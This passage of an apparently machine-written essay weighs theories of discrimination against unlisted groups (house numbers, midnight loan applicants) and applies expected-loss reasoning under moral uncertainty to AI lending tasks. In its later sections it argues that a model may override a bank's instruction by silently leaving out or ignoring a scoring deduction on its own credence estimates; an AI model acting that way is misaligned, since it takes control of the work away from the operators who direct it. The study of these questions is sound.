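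None of the five changes should affect the closed-list copy. The most informative tests would use cases where two reasons conflict. For example, the harm copy should object more to an announced rule that makes people lose their homes than to a secret rule that makes them lose an afternoon, while the control copy should object more to the secret rule.

Every copy should still mark down applicants who have missed three payments. If one stops, it has probably learned to avoid deductions in general. The test cases also shouldn't reuse the training's wording. If the control copy's training repeated the word "secret" a thousand times, the test could instead show an email in which a manager asks staff not to mention the band.

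The researchers would need to judge the copies by their decisions, not their explanations. Kutasov and colleagues noted that a model might recite the constitution without acting on it, and a copy of our model could talk about control while rejecting as many people in band K as before. Detecting gaps of a few points takes a lot of data. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that 1,600 pairs are enough to detect an effect of about 3 points if a fifth of the decisions change. At two decisions per pair, running six versions of the test on eight copies would require 153,600 decisions, and comparing one copy with another would require more.

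If all eight copies behave alike, the reasons made no difference, and a developer would have to train on the particular kinds of group it wants protected. If each copy's behavior depends mainly on the reason it was given, a developer that chooses an explanation for its rules is also choosing which unlisted groups its model will protect. In either case, the decisions of the copy without explanations would show which principle, if any, the model learns from the list alone.

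## Where the accounts disagree and how a model could act

Until somebody runs that experiment, developers can't be sure which principle a model has learned, but they can compare what the six principles would imply in real cases. The table compares them on eight cases from earlier sections. It assumes that the unlisted traits aren't proxies for listed ones, except in Rotterdam, and that advertisers did target unhappy teenagers. "Needs a reason" means the practice is wrong unless the company can justify it. An asterisk marks a verdict a scholar has given on that case or a very similar one.

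| Case | Closed list | Resemblance | Demeaning treatment | Harm | Control | Individual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House-number pricing | Allowed* | Allowed | Allowed | Minor | Needs a reason* | Driving record must count |
| Genetic predisposition | Depends on the list | Unjust, but not discrimination* | Allowed | Wrong if cover is lost | Can be discrimination* | Actual health must count |
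| Vulnerable teenagers | Allowed | Probably allowed | Unclear | Wrong | Needs a reason* | Wrong |
| Hotels for Mac users | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Minor | Needs a reason* | Past bookings must count |
| Rotterdam fraud scores | Wrong to use sex or language | Wrong, and covers single parents | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong to rely on hobbies |
| Digital-footprint credit | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Depends who is refused | Needs a reason* | Credit record must count |
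| Repeated rejection | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Wrong | Needs a reason | Wrong if arbitrary* |
| Loans swayed by tone | Allowed | Unclear | Unclear | Depends who is refused | Needs a reason | Finances should decide |

Only eight of the 48 verdicts have an asterisk, and the other 40 are inferences from what the theorists wrote about other cases. Four of the eight are Wachter's. She names house numbers, capital letters on forms, Apple users and sad teens as examples of the sorting she worries about, but leaves open whether a company could justify it. Her Apple example is also about higher prices, which Orbitz denied charging, so Orbitz's customers may have had more control than the example suggests.

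The verdict on house numbers under the closed list describes the law without defending it. According to Radboud University, where Zuiderveen Borgesius is a professor, Dutch non-discrimination statutes don't prohibit treating people worse for their type of house number. Lippert-Rasmussen and Eidelson disagree about genes. Eidelson's verdict is in the control column because his reason, that nobody should suffer for bad luck at birth, is more about control than individual evidence. The verdict on repeated rejection comes from Creel and Hellman.

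### What divides the verdicts

Much of the disagreement is about whether a group needs a social meaning. House numbers, Macs and digital footprints have little social meaning, so practices that use them are acceptable under the three principles on the left. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that such sorting can still be unfair because it can reinforce economic inequality, rest on criteria that seem irrelevant, or make wrong predictions about individuals. They add that whether a particular practice is unfair depends on all the circumstances. Their three reasons correspond roughly to the three columns on the right.

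Requiring a hostile attitude would clear nearly everyone in the table, since nobody has shown that Orbitz or the Dutch insurers thought less of their customers. This requirement is harder to apply to the loan decisions that tone influenced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two views of what it means to disadvantage someone *because of* a trait. On one, the trait must be among the decision-maker's motivating reasons, while on the other it only has to explain the result. The models that turned down casually written applications rarely gave tone as a reason, so they may not have discriminated in the first sense, but they did in the second.

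The size of the loss matters most under the harm principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a *local* disadvantage, which sets back one part of someone's life, from a *global* one, which leaves them worse off overall. A single refused loan may be only a local disadvantage if another bank approves it, but refusal by every bank is a global one. Lawyers disagree about whether small losses count. According to Wachter, equality bodies in the EU have dismissed slightly higher prices as trivial, but Khaitan and Steel deny that there is any minimum threshold.

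Who bears the loss can matter as much as its size. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe an American online shop that charged rural customers more because they had few other shops nearby. Rural Americans are poorer on average, so the harm principle counts more heavily against charging them extra than against showing Mac users expensive hotels, even if both groups pay the same amount extra.

Cases that otherwise look alike can differ in whether the person could have acted another way. For example, a shopper grouped with people who don't use capital letters can start using them, unlike someone grouped by their genes, which they can't change.

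Some of these disagreements are about facts, but others would remain even if all the facts were known. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) uses the term *moral uncertainty* for this second kind of doubt. For example, finding out who lives at lettered addresses in The Hague might settle whether the letter is a proxy for a listed group, but if it isn't, the question of whether an insurer may charge extra for it would remain.

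### Following one principle, or what they share

A developer could train the model to follow the best-supported principle, so that users know what to expect and testers know what to check. But suppose the developer's *credences* (degrees of confidence) are 30% for the closed list, 20% for control, 15% each for demeaning treatment and individual evidence, and 10% each for harm and resemblance. By the developer's own estimate, the closed list is then the best-supported principle but has a 70% chance of being wrong. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* takes this objection to relying on a single theory from the writer Kyle Bogosian, who adds that moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to work together.

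Alternatively, the model could act only where the principles overlap. Rotterdam is the only row in which something is wrong under every principle, so the model could object there with some confidence. But the closed list never protects an unlisted group, so if all six principles have to agree, the model would protect no more people than if it followed the closed list alone.

Requiring four of the six to agree would remove the veto, but the result would depend on how we count the principles. Alexander, Hellman and Eidelson all explain discrimination as disrespect, so we could count their accounts as one principle or three. Counting also leaves out how confident we are in each principle and how much is at stake.

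### Weighing verdicts by credence and stakes

MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend evaluating each option by asking how good or bad it would be if each theory were true, multiplying each answer by our credence in that theory, and adding up the results. They argue for using this method whenever possible, and against simply following the theory we find most likely.

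In the midnight example, the bank's analyst might ask a model to write a scoring formula that includes the hour. The model can include the hour without comment, include it and tell the analyst about the problem, or leave it out and say so.

Suppose that using the hour carries a moral loss of 20 if it wrongs the applicants and 0 if it doesn't. If the analyst drops the hour seven times in ten when the model raises the problem, the expected loss falls from 20 to 6. If the deduction was acceptable after all, raising the problem carries a loss of 1 for the analyst's time, and overriding the instruction carries a loss of 10.

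| Credence that the deduction wrongs people | Include it without comment | Include it and raise the problem | Leave it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 5% | 1 | 1.25 | 9.5 |
| 35% | 7 | 2.75 | 6.5 |
| 65% | 13 | 4.25 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 20 | 6 | 0 |

With the credences above, only control and a strict reading of individual evidence count against the deduction, and together they have 35%. (The harm principle doesn't count against it if the applicants are no poorer than other people and can easily borrow elsewhere.) Raising the problem has the lowest expected loss when this total is between about 7% and 60%, so the model should include the hour and raise the problem. If the developer were much more confident in control, so that the total rose to 65%, the model should leave the hour out. A model that followed only the most likely principle would never raise the problem, because doing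 so isn't the best option under either verdict.

The stakes can change the answer too. Suppose that every lender in the city will use the formula and that people who are refused may lose their homes. The harm principle now also counts against the deduction, which brings the total against it to 45%. If the loss to a wronged applicant is also five times as bad, the expected loss is 45 for including the hour without comment, about 14 for raising the problem, and 5.5 for leaving the hour out. Leaving the hour out is now the best option, though the developer's confidence in each principle hasn't changed.

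The numbers above for how bad each option is are invented, and so is the assumption that principles as different as control and the closed list can share a scale. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) suggests that when we don't know how theories compare, each should have influence in proportion to our credence in it, however large the numbers it uses. This leads to voting, which can miss a good compromise. Suppose each side gives its favourite option 2 points and its second choice 1, weighted by credence. With 35% credence in the side that prefers leaving the hour out, including it without comment gets 1.3 points, raising the problem gets 1 and leaving it out gets 0.7. Raising the problem would take the analyst only a minute, but the points don't reflect that.

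Bargaining might do better. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes a "moral parliament", in which an AI simulates delegates for each moral theory, with more delegates for theories that are more likely to be right, and follows what they negotiate. The delegates for control might allow the deduction if the bank agreed to announce it. The paper warns that such a parliament doesn't guarantee that an AI will be beneficial.

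Adding up costs also means that a theory we think very unlikely can dominate the decision if the stakes under that theory are enormous. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord call this problem fanaticism in their book *Moral Uncertainty*. If a principle with a 1% credence assigned a cost of 10,000 to every secret rule, it would add 100 to the expected cost of including the hour without comment, far more than everything else in the table.

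The principles may also be compatible. If pluralists such as Moreau are right, harm and lack of control could both be wrongs in the same case, and the credences needn't add up to 100%. The model would then add the wrongs together, which would make the case against the deduction stronger than it appears in the table.

### What each kind of mistake costs

A model can protect too many groups or too few. Suppose a bank earns €100 on each repaid loan and loses €1,000 on each default. It refuses 100 midnight applicants only because of the deduction, and they would have defaulted at the usual 8%. Lending to them would have earned €9,200 and lost €8,000, so the deduction costs the bank €1,200, and 92 people who would have repaid don't get a loan.

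Now take 100 people who have missed three payments, 40 of whom would default on a new loan. If the model also protects them, the bank earns €6,000 and loses €40,000. It will probably recover the €34,000 net loss by charging other borrowers more. So the cost of protecting a group wrongly can range from negligible to serious, depending mainly on how well the trait predicts default. A model that has the figures can estimate this cost before it objects.

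Philosophers disagree about how much of this cost a company should have to bear. In Wachter's survey of the debate, Moreau thinks the duty not to discriminate can hold even if it means losing business or going bankrupt, while Alexander thinks it is too much to expect decision-makers to carry the full cost of correcting past injustice. Both were writing about familiar groups, and it would be harder to ask a bank to risk bankruptcy for a new group, such as people who apply at midnight.

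Overriding users does harm that doesn't appear in the bank's accounts. A company that can't rely on a model to follow instructions may switch to one that never raises objections, and then nobody will mention the hour. The figure of 10 for the harm of overriding the bank was therefore a guess about something important. If the figure were 30, the model would need to be about 83% confident that the deduction was wrong before leaving it out.

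Protecting too few groups is harder to notice than protecting too many. An analyst knows at once when a model refuses to write a formula and can complain to the developer, but the midnight applicants don't know they have anything to complain about. A developer who responds to complaints will therefore tend to correct too much protection sooner than too little.

The people who lose out may still belong to listed groups. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius quote the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's point that there is always proportionately less data about minorities, so predictions about them tend to be worse. A model that tolerates wrong predictions about individuals, as long as no listed trait is involved, may leave minorities with more than their share of the mistakes.

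### What a model can do without refusing

Raising the problem was a good option in the example because it had little downside and often worked. A model can raise it in several ways, which differ in what they require and whom they help.

The model could name the trait, preferably without calling the deduction "discrimination". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that word is often used as an accusation, and here the model would be basing the accusation on disputed theories. Naming the trait doesn't give applicants any control unless the bank passes the information on. The model also has to identify what is affecting its decisions, and the models swayed by tone apparently didn't, or at least didn't write it down.

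Asking for a justification puts the burden on the bank. The model could ask why the hour should matter to a loan, using the three questions that Wachter and Mittelstadt want companies to answer. Companies rarely have a reason to look into this themselves because, as Wachter points out, they can use a correlation without understanding it. But an analyst can reply that late applicants are disorganised without showing that it's true.

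A test is harder to evade by argument. Wachter cites Hellman's view that decision-makers have a duty to check whether their criteria are good proxies for what they want to know. If the formula does nearly as well on old applications without the hour, the analyst can drop it, and nobody has to settle which theory of discrimination is right.

Testing individual decisions takes more care. Changing the hour on an application and comparing approvals misses some effects that comparing scores would reveal. If the pass mark is 60, an applicant whose score drops from 55 to 45 because of the ten-point deduction is refused either way. The analyst also has to decide what else to change, such as whether the daytime version of a night nurse's application should give her a daytime job. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hu has raised this problem for tests of discrimination in general,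 because choosing what to hold constant can assume the answer.

The model could also pass the case to a person, which is the most expensive response. The bank can reduce the cost by reviewing only cases in which the trait decides the result. Suppose it has 600 midnight applications, and 90 of them would score between 60 and 69 without the deduction. Only those 90 people lose a loan because of the hour. A loan officer who spent twenty minutes on each could review them all in 30 hours. But Wachter reports Lippert-Rasmussen's view that accurate information about individuals can cost too much to justify getting it, even if some people are then treated worse than they deserve.

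Human review helps only if the reviewer can get information that the model couldn't, for example by phoning the applicant to ask about a missed payment. A loan officer who sees only the label "cluster 14" can't judge the application any better than the model can.

All of these responses work only if somebody acts on them. If the bank's analyst dropped the hour only one time in ten, raising the problem would have an expected loss of 6.95 at 35% credence, slightly more than the 6.5 for leaving the hour out. A developer could check this by counting how often users change a formula after a model questions it. If they almost never do, the questions mainly make the model look careful.

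### How the task changes the answer

*Accounting for Context* (2026) argues that an AI agent should weigh ethical theories by how well each suits the circumstances, not only by how likely it thinks each is to be correct. Theories that judge an act by its consequences do badly when time and computing power are short. The paper isn't about lending, but a model scoring a single loan application faces a similar limit because it has little information about consequences. It would therefore make sense to give the harm principle less influence there than when the model designs a formula.

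A model deciding about a person may have nobody to ask. If it can return only a score, it has to apply the deduction or ignore it. In the example, the expected losses at 35% were 7 for including the hour without comment and 6.5 for leaving it out. If the same figures apply to scoring one applicant, overriding the bank is slightly better than applying the deduction. A developer who wants models to follow instructions therefore has a good reason to let them add a note. The model could then apply the ten-point deduction, record that the applicant would have passed without it, and mark the case for review.

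A model asked to design a formula has the most options short of refusing, because in one reply it can point out the hour, ask why it matters and run the comparison itself. Refusing to write the formula would rarely be justified for an unlisted trait, because the analyst could restore the deduction with one line of code without hearing about the problem.

When a model writes about a group, there is often nothing to test. If asked for a joke about people who apply for loans at 2 a.m., it can make fun of the length of the form instead of the applicants. It should decline to write advertisements aimed at teenagers who feel worthless, because the marketing team chose that trait deliberately, and naming it or asking for a reason would change nothing.
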